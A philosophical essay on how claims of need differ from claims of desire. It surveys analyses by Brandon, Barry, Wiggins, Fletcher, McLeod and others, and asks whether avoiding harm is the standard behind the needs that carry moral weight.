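# Needs, desires and the standards that claims of need presuppose

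## What does a claim of need say that a claim of desire does not?

A need is something that a person, organism or thing must have to reach some end or condition. A desire, or want, is a state of mind. People mix the two in everyday speech, as when they say they need a holiday, but claims of need usually carry more weight in arguments about what people owe one another. A parent who refuses a child medicine has far more to explain than one who refuses a second ice cream. Need plays a part in theories of justice, social policy and education. In Karl Marx's formula of 1875, a communist society gives "to each according to his needs", and some educational theorists base the whole curriculum on the needs of the child.

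Philosophers disagree about whether needs deserve this weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes both sides. Some writers think that nobody can understand moral obligation without reference to needs. Others, including the political theorist Brian Barry, think that every claim of need tacitly refers to some further end and gets whatever force it has from that end. To judge between these views, we have to know what a claim of need amounts to, and a small domestic disagreement shows most of this.

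In *O Reason not the Need* (Brandon, 1980), Mary tells John that she needs a new dress, and John tells her that she doesn't. Anyone who considers this year's fashions, which Mary lacks, will agree with her, while anyone who looks in her overflowing wardrobe will agree with John. Both can be right because each has left unsaid what the dress is needed for. Mary needs a new dress to keep up with fashion, but not to be respectable. Their claims therefore don't contradict each other, though they may still disagree about whether fashion is worth the money.

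### The full form of the claim

A statement is elliptical when it leaves out a part that someone must supply before anyone can judge it true or false. Brandon offers a rough test: ask whether the statement, as it stands, is one that a person could check. Where that leaves doubt, look for a case like Mary and John's, in which two people seem to contradict each other and yet both may be right. "Mary needs a new dress" turns out to be elliptical on either test. Spelled out, the claim has four places:

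> A needs X to reach Y in circumstances C. That is: in C, A does not reach Y without X.

The table fills the four places for some of Brandon's examples, with the unstated parts supplied.

| A | X, the means | Y, the standard | C, the circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | a new dress | keeping up with fashion | this year's styles and the clothes she owns |
| a householder | a connector for two pieces of wire | a light a long way from the socket | a flex that is too short |
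| a car | an adjustment to its timing | running properly | an engine out of tune |
| water | a temperature of 202°F | boiling | the air pressure at Denver |

In the claim "A needs X for Y", A can be a person, a group or a thing. X, the means, can be an object, an act, a treatment or a physical condition. Y is the standard, meaning the end, level or condition that A cannot reach without X. Changing only Y can change whether the claim is true. The householder needs the connector to rig up the light but not to cook the dinner.

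C covers the facts that speakers hold fixed. Water needs to reach 212°F to boil at sea level but only about 202°F in Denver, a mile up, so a change of place alone changes the need. Speakers leave out C nearly as often as they leave out Y. Brandon thinks this omission does less damage, because people usually agree on which circumstances they mean. They usually do, but one of his examples shows how C can matter politically. He writes that he needs to sell his labour to live in the world as it is, but would not need to in some imaginable social orders. A speaker who says that workers need jobs takes the present order as given, and a critic of that order may not want to do so.

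The word "must" is a little too strong here, as Brandon admits in a footnote. Mary could also keep up with fashion by dyeing her hair phosphorescent green and flaunting an old dress. A person who needs a match to light a fire could use a flame-thrower instead, and the match would be useless without oxygen. Brandon borrows the philosopher J. L. Mackie's term for such a thing, an inus condition, which means an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. A match, oxygen and dry wood are together enough for a fire. Other combinations would also be enough, but this one fails without the match. Much ordinary talk of need is of this looser kind, where X is indispensable to the way people expect to reach Y.

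The context must supply a particular Y, because if "A needs X" meant only that there is some end for which A must have X, almost every claim of need would be true. A man who says he needs a gold bathtub would be right, since he needs it to own the most expensive bathroom in the street. As Brandon argues, hearers assume that the speaker has in mind one of a fairly small range of ends that someone might think worthwhile, and they consider whether A needs X for that end. Some philosophers deny that claims about life and health leave any end to be supplied, but it is hard to avoid the four-place form for claims about dresses, connectors and car engines.

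### Need and desire

Suppose now that Mary tells John that she *wants* a new dress. John can no longer answer her by pointing at the wardrobe. To deny her claim, he would have to hold that she is lying or mistaken about what she wants. She may want the dress for a wedding or just to have it, but the truth of her claim doesn't depend on any further purpose. A claim of desire relates a person to an object, without reference to a standard that the object helps the person meet.

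This is why someone can need a thing without wanting it, or the reverse. Brandon needs to license his car but does not want to. He wants endless supplies of Château Lafite but would not hope to convince anyone that he needs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of young children, who often do not want the food they need because they fail to see its importance.

Unlike needs, desires also depend on how a person thinks of the thing desired. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C to recover. Vitamin C is ascorbic acid, so he needs ascorbic acid, even if he has never heard of it. But he may not want ascorbic acid; he may want a lemon, or only want his gums to stop bleeding.

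So A does not have to have a mind. A tomato plant needs light to set fruit, and the car in the table needs its timing adjusted, though neither wants anything. A newborn baby needs warmth to stay alive but has formed no plan to stay alive. In such cases the standard cannot be A's own aim, but it may be someone else's purpose, as with the car, or a condition that an observer picks out, such as survival. We therefore have to ask whose standard a claim of need relies on in a way that we do not for a claim of desire, because a desire always belongs to somebody.

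Some things that people call needs are better described as ends. The psychologist Abraham Maslow ranked human needs in a hierarchy, from bodily requirements such as food, through safety, love and esteem, to "self-actualisation", and he counted knowledge and the music of Bach among the needs near the top. Brandon objects that these belong in the place of Y. A student may need to understand Gödel's theorems to pass an examination, but someone who delights in them for their own sake does not need them *for* anything, although he will need books and leisure to pursue them. Saying that he needs them for self-fulfilment is a tautology if fulfilment just means having what one most cares about.

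Brandon considers a more serious defence of Maslow, that people whose higher wants go unsatisfied may fall mentally ill. Whether they do is an empirical question once we define mental illness, and Brandon is sceptical. Even if they do, he suggests, the cause is probably the frustration of their major projects, whatever those happen to be, so it would not show that human beings in general need Bach in the way they need particular vitamins.

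Brandon thinks people keep tying need and desire together, despite the difference between the two ideas, because they reserve the word "need" for whatever serves the ends they consider vital and use "want" for things they could do without. Freedom from starvation then sounds like a need and a taste in music like a mere want, and the choice of word makes the vital thing look objective. Brandon rejects this objectivity even for survival. In his view, the nature of things no more requires survival than it requires a preference for Bach, and an evaluation that everyone shares is still an evaluation. Many philosophers of need would dispute his view of survival, but his account of how people choose between the two words does not depend on it.

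A sceptic might also object that a need is only a desire that society has come to expect to see satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that refrigeration, central heating and Internet access were once seen as things people merely wanted and are now widely seen as needs. The four-place form suggests a better account of at least some of these cases. When banks close their branches and employers take applications only online, circumstances have changed, and a person needs an Internet connection to do what she used to do without one. With central heating, the standard may have risen, as people have come to expect more of a decent home. In both cases, how strongly anyone desires the thing is irrelevant. The sceptic is right, though, that a rising standard can create a new need without any change in the people who have it.

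### Needs as shortfalls from a norm

An older analysis is more specific about the standard. On this view, saying that someone needs something implies an accepted norm, a shortfall from it, and a recognised means of closing the gap. Philosophers of politics and education developed the view around 1960. Its usual sources are Benn and Peters's *Social Principles and the Democratic State* (1959), B. Paul Komisar's 1961 essay on the "needs-curriculum", and the work of the English philosopher of education R. F. Dearden.

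The idea was already familiar to people who planned school courses. The philosopher of education Noddings quotes Ralph Tyler's influential 1949 book on the curriculum, which explains how a study of pupils can yield educational objectives. The planner has to compare facts about the pupils with "some conception of acceptable norms", and the gap between a pupil's present condition and the norm is what people generally call a need. If a school expects nine-year-olds to read a simple story unaided and one of them cannot, the gap is his need in Tyler's sense, whatever his own wishes. In the three-part analysis, the need is instead the thing that would close the gap, such as daily practice with an adult. Noddings calls needs in Tyler's sense inferred, because somebody other than the learner works them out, and they may conflict with the needs that the learner expresses.

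Research on poverty illustrates the three parts. *Principles of social welfare* (Spicker, 1988) describes how Charles Booth, in his studies of Victorian England, took food, clothing, fuel and shelter as the basic needs and treated people as poor when they lacked the money for them. Subsistence was the norm and the missing income was the shortfall. Seebohm Rowntree later took up the question of means. Critics had argued that people were poor because they managed their money badly, in which case advice on housekeeping might have closed the gap. Rowntree's survey showed that many families needed more money, because they would still fall below subsistence if they budgeted perfectly, allowed themselves no luxuries and walked everywhere.

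The same household may be in need under one norm and not under another. The sociologist Peter Townsend, whom Spicker also discusses, counted people as poor when they went without the diets, amenities and activities customary in their society. Keith Joseph, a former Conservative minister, and Jonathan Sumption replied in 1979 that a family is poor if it cannot afford to eat, but that being unable to afford "endless smokes" does not make it poor. Two investigators could agree on every item of a family's income and spending and still disagree about whether it is poor. This would be the same kind of disagreement as Mary and John's, but with far more at stake.

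The norm analysis works well for the claims people make on schools and welfare offices, but less well for need in general. One difficulty is that a need does not require a shortfall. People need oxygen to breathe, and most of them have plenty. Nor does lacking something establish a need for it. Brandon lacks a private income, but it does not follow that he needs one. He thinks people confuse needing with lacking because they mostly talk about needs when they are deciding what to do, and there is then seldom any point in mentioning what a person already has, unless somebody means to take it away.

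The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosophers Garrett Thomson and Soran Reader, distinguishes *dispositional* needs from *occurrent* ones. Human beings have a dispositional need for sleep at all times. Someone who has gone twenty-four hours without sleep also has an occurrent need for it, but someone who has just woken from a good night's rest does not. The shortfall in the norm analysis applies to occurrent needs, which are the ones that call for action.

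The other difficulty is that the analysis requires the standard to be "accepted". We can say what water needs in order to boil at Denver, though no community upholds a norm that it should boil there. The analysis attributes to every claim of need a feature of the claims that interest teachers and administrators, whose standards usually have some institution or shared expectation behind them. Dearden and Brandon disagree about whether the standard must also be a *good* one.

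### Where the evaluation lies

Dearden argues that when people say what children need, they not only describe what the children lack but also imply that having it would be in some way desirable or valuable. One therefore has to "look behind statements of need to the values that are guiding them". He thinks this explains why supporters of every educational ideology can appeal to children's needs, and why those needs differ so much between ideologies. Brandon takes his target from Dearden's 1968 book, *The Philosophy of Primary Education*. Dearden's example there is a pay claim. He writes that teachers need another £300 "only if it is a good thing to have one's salary so advanced".

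Brandon calls this simply wrong. Teachers may have needed the £300 to reach parity with some other ill-paid group, and if so, they needed it for that purpose whether or not anybody thought parity worthwhile. He sides with the philosopher Alan White, who treats claims of need as objective and factual in *Modal Thinking* (1975). Dearden's sentence has no Y and attaches the value directly to the rise in salary. If parity is the Y, the value of the rise depends on the value of parity, and whether a smaller sum would have been enough is a question of fact, separate from whether parity matters.

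Brandon accepts that evaluation plays a part, but he places it in the context surrounding a claim of need rather than in the claim itself. A speaker who tells a meeting that teachers need £300 normally assumes that the end the money would serve is worth pursuing, and hearers rely on this assumption to work out which end the speaker means. If they share the evaluation and the claim is true, they have a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to see that the teachers get the money.

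We can test Dearden's condition with a claim of need whose end nobody endorses. Brandon guesses that a small baby needs at least four hours in a medium oven to be well cooked. He is echoing *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift's 1729 satire recommending the children of the Irish poor as food, and he later says that he does not endorse anything of the kind. Whether his guess is right depends on ovens and meat. If Dearden's condition held, the claim could be true only if it were good to have babies well cooked, so anyone could dismiss it as false without knowing anything about cooking, which cannot be right. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lead to the same result. Terrorists need access to bomb-making equipment, and an arsonist may need a match, which gives nobody a reason to hand him one. A detective can work out that the arsonist needed a ladder to reach the window,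 and go looking for it, without approving of the fire.

Dearden could reply that the match is good from the arsonist's point of view, but "good for the arsonist's purposes" means only that it serves them, which repeats the factual claim. A more promising reply is that "need" has a purely technical sense in kitchens and police stations and an evaluative one in schools. But the same is true of school examples when somebody states the end. A teacher who despises the entrance examination can say, without contradicting herself, that the children need Latin to pass it and that passing it is worthless. She would sound odd if she said only that the children need Latin and then denied that there is any reason for them to have it, but the oddness disappears as soon as she mentions the examination. We would expect this if the evaluation came from the hearer's guess about an unstated end, and it is hard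 to explain if the evaluation is part of what "need" means.

So Brandon's argument is the stronger one, with the reservation that many of the words that fill the place of Y are themselves evaluative, such as "respectable", "healthy", "decent" and even "well cooked". Brandon recognises this, since he treats John's claim as factual only "granted criteria for respectability" and allows for differing tastes in roast meat. Where people dispute the criteria, they will have to do some evaluating before there is a definite fact to look for. But someone can apply a criterion without endorsing it. A historian can establish what a Victorian clerk needed to be respectable by his neighbours' standards, and still think those standards absurd.

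In practice, Dearden and Brandon give much the same advice, which is to identify the end and argue about that. They differ over what someone who rejects the end should say. On Dearden's account, John should tell Mary that she does not need the dress. On Brandon's, he should admit that she needs it to keep up with fashion and ask why she wants to keep up. Brandon's reply is more accurate, and it lets Mary respond to the point on which they disagree.

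Elliptical claims also tend to prevent this reply. Speakers usually leave out the contentious part, so their evaluation can go unchallenged while everyone examines a factual statement that may well be true. Brandon sees a kind of bad faith in this, a wish to shift responsibility for one's own valuing onto the nature of things. Tomlinson (2011), in *The Educational needs of ethnic minority children*, credits Dearden with a similar observation from 1972, that the idea of need attracts educationalists because it seems to offer an escape from arguments about values and power. She adds that those who accept the idea uncritically can assume that experts will decide what the needs are without difficulty.

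Leaving out the purpose of a need can mislead even when nobody objects to that purpose. Suppose a country needs X₁ for one purpose and X₂ for another. Brandon suggests that people who hear only that it needs X₁ and X₂ will easily take the list to be complete, and think there is nothing else to worry about once the country has both. He thinks much of the debate of his day about "our" need for technologists went this way. The technologists may well have been necessary for something, but training them would have provided only for that purpose, which nobody had stated.

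## Is the question "What for?" always in order?

Councillors who hear that teachers need another £300 can ask what the teachers need it for, and the answer may decide whether they get it. Brian Barry thought the same question is in order whenever anyone claims to need anything, including food and medicine, and he concluded that political philosophy can do without a separate theory of need. Philosophers who give needs a special standing have been responding to his three-page discussion in *Political Argument* (1965) ever since.

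### Barry's argument

Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Whenever someone claims that A needs X, it makes sense to ask what A needs X for.
2. The answer names an end, Y, so the full claim is that A must have X in order to reach Y.
3. The claim gives people a reason to provide X only if Y is worth pursuing, and the reason is no stronger than the case for Y.
4. Whatever justifying force the claim has therefore comes from Y. Once we know which ends matter, "need" requires no further account of its own.

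Hospital managers, for example, may say they need a second scanner. There is a strong reason to buy it if patients are waiting months for a diagnosis, but a much weaker one if the managers only want to match a rival hospital. They need the scanner for their purpose in both cases, so the need cannot explain why one reason is stronger than the other.

Barry saw that claims about people's needs bring only a few ends to mind. When someone says that a child needs something, for example, hearers think of ends such as health. He did not think that this made need an independent idea. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that need is "still derivative and the only interesting questions arise in connection with the ends". Even if there are only a few ends, we still have to ask how much each of them matters.

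Alan White, a later writer often cited alongside Barry, says in *Modal Thinking* that if A needs to do something, there must be something for which A has to do it, and that a claim that omits this is elliptical. But White speaks of "end-states" rather than ends. McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, argues that White means any outcome, whether or not anybody aims at it, and points out that White accepts needs that do not depend on minds. White therefore supports the claim that something always fills the place of Y, without agreeing that it is always somebody's purpose.

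Antony Flew, in *The Politics of Procrustes* (1981), goes further than Barry in the other direction and ties needs to desires, saying that "it is never inept to ask: 'What for?'" In his examples, he needs food and drink to maintain life and health, just as he needs a lift to get to Manchester in the morning. He treats a claim of need like a hypothetical imperative, an instruction that applies only to people with a certain aim, such as "if you want to be in Manchester, you must have the lift." When people are in no condition to want anything, Flew says that their needs depend on what they would want if they could. On this view, an unconscious patient needs fluids because she would want to live if she were awake.

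### Wiggins's two senses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the question "What for?" on two cases. If somebody says that Mary needs a hat, we may well ask what for, and learn that she needs it to avoid sunburn. The answer is informative because she might have needed the hat for a wedding instead. It would be bizarre to ask the same question if somebody said that the baby needed its nappy changed. We could add a goal to that sentence, but it would tell nothing new to anyone who knows what babies and nappies are.

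This contrast is real, but an odd question can still have an answer. A visitor who had never looked after a baby could sensibly ask "What for?", and would learn that a dirty nappy gives the baby sores. So the nappy example shows only that some ends are too obvious to need stating, which Barry had already allowed.

The philosopher David Wiggins gives a better example in "Claims of Need", first published in 1985. A man says he needs £200 to buy a suit. We may agree that a suit costs that much and still tell him he doesn't need £200, because he doesn't need a suit. If every claim of need were elliptical, he could refute us by repeating what the money is for. Wiggins thinks this would be a deliberate misunderstanding, according to *Absolute Biological Needs* (McLeod, 2014). To answer us, the man has to show that he cannot get on without the suit, or that his life will be blighted without it.

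Wiggins concludes that "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, the purpose can be almost anything, and the speaker or the context has to supply it. In the absolute sense, the purpose is "fixed in virtue of the meaning of the word", so the hearer doesn't have to supply one. A person needs something absolutely if, things being as they are, he must have it to avoid being harmed.

Garrett Thomson defends a similar distinction in *Needs* (1987), though he stresses what the two kinds of claim have in common. On his account, both in effect have the four-place form and differ only in what can fill the place of Y. Y must be one of A's aims if the need is instrumental, and A's not suffering serious harm if it is fundamental.

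Both men think this blocks the second step of Barry's argument. They say that avoiding harm is already part of what needing means in the absolute sense, so it is not a further end that explains why the thing is a need. On their view, "because she needs it" is a complete reason for helping a stranger.

This reply weakens Barry's position less than it may seem to. An antidote's purpose is part of the word's meaning, so nobody who understands the word asks what antidotes are for. Yet antidotes matter only because it matters that people are not poisoned. Similarly, Barry could concede to Wiggins that avoiding harm is part of the meaning of "need" and still hold that avoiding harm provides all the justification. He would have to give up the claim that every statement of need is incomplete, but he could still claim that needs derive their importance from something else.

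### Brandon's default

Brandon, in *The Philosophy of Need*, accepts most of Wiggins's observations but denies that they call for a second sense of "need". He compares "A needs X" with "A is to the left of B". To judge whether a church is to the left of a traveller, we have to know which way the traveller is facing. People can leave the direction unstated because they usually assume the same one.

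When nobody states what X is for, and nothing in the conversation suggests a particular purpose, hearers who know nothing of A's private projects can only assume an end that they could attribute to any A, such as staying alive or avoiding harm. Brandon's article *Is "A needs X" Elliptical?* (1993) connects this with the philosopher Paul Grice's view that people in conversation expect one another to say as much as the occasion requires. A speaker who leaves out the end implies that her hearers can work it out.

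On this account, the man who wants a suit is in the same position as Mary and John with their dress. He needs £200 to buy a suit but not to escape harm. When we tell him flatly that he doesn't need the money, we have switched to the default purpose, escaping harm, and he misses the point if he switches back to buying the suit. By Brandon's earlier test, this is a sign that the claim is elliptical. Similarly, two drivers approaching from opposite directions can disagree about whether the church is on the left, and we do not conclude that "left" has two senses.

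He also notes that the question "What for?" comes to an end with wants much as it does with needs. We want money for a ticket and a ticket for the concert, and we want to go to the concert just because we like the music. No one would posit a special sense of "want" for the last of these.

So far Brandon's account explains the same facts as Wiggins's more simply. It also fits some public claims of need better. When people say that the country needs more motorways or nuclear power stations, Wiggins takes them to mean that it will suffer serious harm without them. Brandon thinks they more likely mean something vaguer, that life cannot otherwise go on much as it has. He suggests that Wiggins prefers the stricter reading partly because it makes these claims false. Wiggins had defended needs in response to plans in the late 1960s for motorways around London, which he thought sacrificed some people's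 vital interests to a less important benefit for many others.

Brandon would rather grant that the planners need the roads for some end and then argue about that end, as with Mary's dress. He worries that a strict absolute sense of "need" is as useful to a mean official as to a defender of the poor. In *King Lear*, the old king's daughters cut down his retinue of a hundred knights by asking what need he has of them. Nobody needs a hundred knights to survive but, as Wiggins himself remarks, an abdicated king in Lear's position did need them. In the end, Brandon suspects that he and Wiggins disagree less about the word "need" than about which ends deserve priority.

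### "Needs" as a kind of "must"

Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, also gives "need" only one sense, but he drops the assumption that what completes a claim of need must be an end. He starts from the linguist Angelika Kratzer's 1977 account of "must". People say that John must tell the truth, that he must take more exercise, that he must be here by three because the roads are quiet, and that what goes up must come down. The first claim is about morality and the last about the laws of nature. Kratzer explains such differences with a single sense of "must", where philosophers used to posit several. To say that something must be so is to say that it is so in all the relevant possibilities that conform to some law or standard. The sentence may name the standard ("morally speaking, …") or leave it to the context.

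"Needs" is used much like "must". "I need to leave now" and "I must leave now" are equivalent. It is odd to say that Hillary must have water but doesn't need it, unless the speaker has changed standards halfway through. And the natural answer to "Must I?" is "No, you needn't." Fletcher therefore analyses "needs" in the same way as "must". A claim of need is about what holds in all the relevant possibilities where some standard is met, or where a standard is met and some further state of affairs comes about. The meaning of "needs" does not restrict what the standard may be.

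Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of 'Need'*, sets out the underlying theory more exactly. We begin with the possibilities that share the actual circumstances up to the present, including the laws of nature. Linguists call this set the *modal base*, and it corresponds to C in the four-place form. The standard, Y, supplies a list of ideals, which linguists call the *ordering source*. One possibility ranks above another if it satisfies all the ideals that the other satisfies and at least one more. Best(C, Y) is the set of possibilities that have no other ranked above them. Then:

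> "It needs to be that P" is true if and only if P holds in every possibility in Best(C, Y).

The table applies Fletcher's account to three of his examples, one of which has several readings. Hillary is Hillary Clinton, who was then seeking the Democratic nomination for president, and Blatter is Sepp Blatter, the former president of FIFA.

| Claim | Standard | What the claim amounts to |
|---|---|---|
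| Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination | the election rules | whenever people follow the rules and she wins, she has 2,383 delegates |
| Blatter needs to be punished | morality | in every possibility that conforms to morality, someone punishes him |
| Hillary needs water (she is badly dehydrated) | her own good | whenever she avoids harm, she has water |
| Hillary needs water (a law obliges citizens to carry it) | the law | whenever she obeys the law, she has water |
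| Hillary needs water (her prize plants are dry) | her aim of keeping the plants healthy | whenever the plants stay healthy, she has water |

"Hillary needs water" has the same grammar on all three readings, so we cannot recognise the important needs, as some philosophers have hoped to, by the absence of a phrase such as "to win the nomination". The example also shows that a single meaning of "needs" can explain what Wiggins posited two meanings to explain.

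The claim about Blatter shows why the theory ranks possibilities instead of considering only perfect ones. In a morally perfect world he would have done nothing wrong, and nobody would punish him. But the modal base holds the past fixed, so every possibility it contains includes his wrongdoing. According to the speaker, the best of these possibilities are the ones in which he is punished.

Blatter's case is also awkward for the view that "What for?" is always in order. Someone who wants him punished to deter others can readily answer the question. But someone who thinks he simply deserves it would answer by describing what he did, without mentioning anything the punishment is meant to achieve. We can ask her by what standard he needs to be punished, but she need not have a purpose in mind. Barry's defenders could call justice the "end" here, but they would then be using "end" for any standard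 at all.

Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, points out that when we say an employee needs firing, the firing is not a need *of his*. It serves some moral end, or an end of ours. The same is true of Blatter's punishment, so we can learn about the verb "needs" from this example, but not much about the needs that people have.

The analysis has another odd result. Since two and two make four in every possibility, "Hillary needs two and two to make four" comes out true. Fletcher accepts that such claims are true but says they are weird to assert. The oddity arises because, on this analysis, anything that always accompanies meeting a standard is needed, even if it does not help anyone to meet it, whereas ordinary talk of means is more selective.

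Wiggins had offered a similarly structured analysis. As Colton summarises it, a person needs something if she has it in every realistically conceivable future in which she is unharmed. But Wiggins makes harm part of the meaning of "need" in its absolute sense, whereas for Fletcher the standard depends on context. Fletcher thus agrees with Barry and Brandon that a hearer who does not know the standard does not know what the speaker is claiming. He also agrees with Wiggins that many claims of need are not about means to somebody's goals, and that some carry moral weight because of the kind of necessity they express.

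### Needing and having a need

Shaw thinks Fletcher concedes slightly too little to Wiggins. Suppose an evil king, ordering Tom's execution, says "Tom needs to be executed." This is true by the standard of the king's decree, but it would be false to say that Tom *has a need* to be executed. Similarly, we can say that the noise needs to be kept below 80 decibels, but not that it has a need to be kept there. In other cases, "has a need" applies but "needs" does not. A doctor treating a heroin addict in withdrawal may say that the addict has a need to inject, but deny that he needs to.

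Shaw explains these differences by grammar. In "Tom seems to be sleeping", the verb applies to the whole thought that Tom is sleeping, so we can also say "It seems that Tom is sleeping." In "Tom wants to sleep", the verb relates Tom to something, and we can't say "It wants that Tom sleeps." "Needs to" can work like "seems to", and it does in the king's remark, which therefore attributes no need to Tom. "Has a need to" always works like "wants to".

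Shaw argues that when a sentence does attribute a need to its subject, the standard must come from that subject. The standard is usually the subject's welfare, in a broad sense that covers plants as well as people, though a powerful desire can take its place, as in the addict's case. It sounds wrong to say that Tom has a need for plastic surgery if he merely dislikes his nose, but it sounds rather better if he has been obsessed with his nose for years.

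Some of these judgements are delicate, and readers may not share all of them. But if Shaw is broadly right, Wiggins had noticed a real way of understanding "A needs X" that favours A's own welfare. This may not require two meanings of the word, although Shaw leaves open whether linguists will have to accept two. Barry still has no reason to give up his position on justification. Plants also have welfare in this broad sense, so Shaw gets from needs to moral reasons by adding a separate premise that the subject has moral status.

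### Can ethics rest on need?

Fletcher uses his account to assess two positions. *Moderate* needs theorists hold that one kind of need is especially important because it is connected with a particular state, such as survival or freedom from harm. *Ambitious* theorists add that these needs are fundamental to morality and that claims about them cannot be restated in other terms. Gillian Brock and Soran Reader, who take the ambitious view, argue that theories based on values, rules or character all have to use the idea of need to explain ordinary acts of help, where "because she needed it" is justification enough.

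The moderate position holds up fairly well. There are different kinds of need because there are different standards, some of which are moral or concern a person's good. Fletcher doubts only that a single state underlies all the important claims of need. "The patient's wishes need to be respected" and "Hillary needs water" both matter, but apparently for different reasons.

Against the ambitious position, Fletcher asks which standard the important needs involve. If it is morality, then "Hillary needs water" means that morality requires Hillary to have water. "Because she needed it" then cannot justify helping her, since it only repeats that helping her is required. Fletcher imagines someone who claims that etiquette is the foundation of morals, but who uses "the requirements of etiquette" to mean the requirements of morality. This person would only have renamed morality, without showing anything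 about the importance of etiquette.

The moral reading also gives wrong answers. A man lies unconscious and severely dehydrated where nobody can reach him. No one has a duty to give him water, because no one can, but he still needs it. And if there were no moral duties at all, people would still need food.

The ambitious theorist does better to say that the standard is the person's own good. Fletcher thinks the most plausible version of this view is that people need whatever they must have to avoid harm, though he does not claim to have settled this. He concludes that we "don't need needs-talk", because on that version we can replace every important claim of need with a claim about avoiding harm, and harm is what matters morally.

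This argument is stronger against the claim that need is irreducible than against the claim that it is fundamental. A chemist can restate every claim about water as a claim about H₂O, but water is no less important to someone who is thirsty. If our duties rest on what people must have to avoid harm, they rest on needs, whichever word we use. But Brock and Reader must give up the claim that even a complete theory of harm or well-being would leave something out, which was their reason for asking moral philosophers to start again from need.

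They might answer by defining the important needs without mentioning harm. They do say that a being with such a need cannot go on as the being it is unless the need is met. But survival then replaces harm as the standard, and a critic can restate the claims in terms of survival. A critic can do the same with any explicit standard. Fletcher reaches a conclusion close to Barry's without assuming that every need serves a purpose.

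The necessity involved in the important needs might be biological, in which case it would depend on neither morality nor anyone's aims. Fletcher mentions this possibility but sets it aside for lack of space.

### Needs in a world without purposes

McLeod considers something close to this possibility without deciding how many senses "need" has. *Instrumentalism* is his name for the view that every need exists because of some end, goal or purpose, which may belong to the being that has the need or to another. *Absolutism* is the view that some needs depend on no purpose. This is a disagreement about the world. People could have a special word for needs that are independent of purposes even if there were no such needs, just as they have a word for witches. And there could be such needs even if "need" had only one meaning and every sentence containing it were elliptical.

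McLeod thinks that instrumentalists have missed this because they treat several claims as one. They say that whatever A needs, A needs for something; that "A needs X" is short for "A needs X in order to do F"; that F is always an end, goal or purpose; and that the need exists because of that end, goal or purpose. An absolutist can accept the first claim. A wild plant needs water to survive, but its survival is an outcome that nobody has to intend. So even if "What for?" is always in order, it does not follow that needs depend on purposes.

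Wiggins's distinction between two senses of "need" therefore doesn't settle the issue either. If the meaning of the word already fixes a purpose, there is still a purpose, which could satisfy an instrumentalist. McLeod adds that Wiggins's definition, which equates absolute need with what one needs instrumentally to avoid harm, makes absolute need look like a special kind of instrumental need. It cannot be that, because many organisms have needs but no aims, including some whose survival nobody else wants.

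Flew's arguments are weak once these claims are separated. He reasoned that if I want the end, I must have the means. But that "must" relies on a fact that does not depend on what I want. If I want to breathe, I must have oxygen only because human beings cannot breathe without it, whether or not they want to breathe.

McLeod then asks instrumentalists what they mean by a purpose. If a purpose is something a conscious agent has in mind, a world without minds would have no needs in it, and plants that grew before there were animals would not have needed light or water. P.-E. Liss, an instrumentalist who writes about health care, says that a man who intends to starve himself to death does not need food, but it seems truer to say that he needs it and is refusing it. Babies are also a problem for this view, since someone has to meet their needs before they can form any aims.

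If instrumentalists widen "purpose" to include the functions of roots and lungs, McLeod replies that they have the explanation backwards, because biologists explain what roots are for by the plant's need for water. He also argues that an organism and the needs of its species always exist together, so neither depends on the other. An opponent could resist that step, since it relies on a notion of dependence that he does not fully explain. But an instrumentalist who counts a plant's survival as a purpose no longer holds that needs depend on somebody's aims, and that claim was what made instrumentalism a challenge to people who think needs are objective. Shaw (2024), in *Needs as Causes*, similarly treats needs as part of the causal order, since unmet needs cause people harm.

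McLeod's case for absolute needs is convincing, at least for biological needs, but it does little to undermine Barry's point about justification. McLeod quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who said that an organism needs a certain environment if it won't flourish without it, whatever you want. Whether you want the organism to flourish determines only whether that fact has "the slightest influence on your actions". Bindweed in a flower bed needs water just as the roses do, but a gardener who knows this still has no reason to water it.

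## Is avoiding harm the standard behind the needs that matter?

The gardener can ignore what the bindweed needs because he does not care whether it lives. Few people would accept that as an excuse for ignoring a thirsty child. Most philosophers who give special weight to people's needs say that the standard behind those needs is avoiding harm.

Joel Feinberg's *Social Philosophy* (1973) states the idea most simply, saying that a person needs something if he will come to harm without it. David Miller's *Social Justice* (1976), which Fletcher quotes, treats "A needs X" and "A will suffer harm if he lacks X" as equivalent. Miller later measured harm against what a society regards as a decent life. Avoiding harm is also the standard for Wiggins's absolute needs and Thomson's fundamental needs, though Thomson requires the harm to be serious.

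The standard of avoiding harm covers food, insulin and friendship, and which of them a person needs depends on her circumstances. It also explains an inference that Fletcher finds hard to fault: if someone will be harmed without something, she needs it. The inference holds even if the harm is only a headache and the thing needed is a painkiller. But a need for a painkiller has much less claim on other people than a need for insulin, so a theory of the needs that matter has to distinguish among the needs that meet this standard.

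### Wiggins's vital needs

For Wiggins, a person absolutely needs what she must have to escape harm, and he explains this "must" by comparing possible futures. As Colton reconstructs it, the comparison goes like this:

1. Start from the time t at which the person has the need, and keep the laws of nature and everything that has happened before t.
2. Consider how things could go on from there. Leave out futures that nobody can realistically envisage, given the technology, economy and politics of the day, and futures that involve unacceptable acts.
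3. She needs to have x at a time t₁ if, for some time t₂, there is at least one remaining future in which she is unharmed at t₂, and she has x at t₁ in every such future.

Someone whose shoes have worn out may therefore need money for a new pair even if she could easily steal one, because the second step excludes futures in which she steals. Wiggins wanted to know which needs could support people's claims on their society, and for this purpose a need that only a theft or a miracle could remove is still a need. But the restriction also means that specifying C, the circumstances, involves some moral judgement before anyone considers what harm is.

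He then grades needs in four ways. A need is *bad* to the extent that going without would do great harm, and *urgent* to the extent that the person must have the thing soon. It is *entrenched* if no change people could realistically make would let her avoid harm without it. It is *substitutable* if something else would do once we slightly lower the standard for judging whether she has been harmed.

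Suppose a woman in a village without buses needs a car to get to a hospital for kidney dialysis. Her need for the car is bad, because she will die without dialysis, and urgent if her next session is tomorrow. But it is not very entrenched, since the council could start a bus service, and it is substitutable, since lifts from a neighbour would be almost as good. It would be much harder to find a substitute for the dialysis itself.

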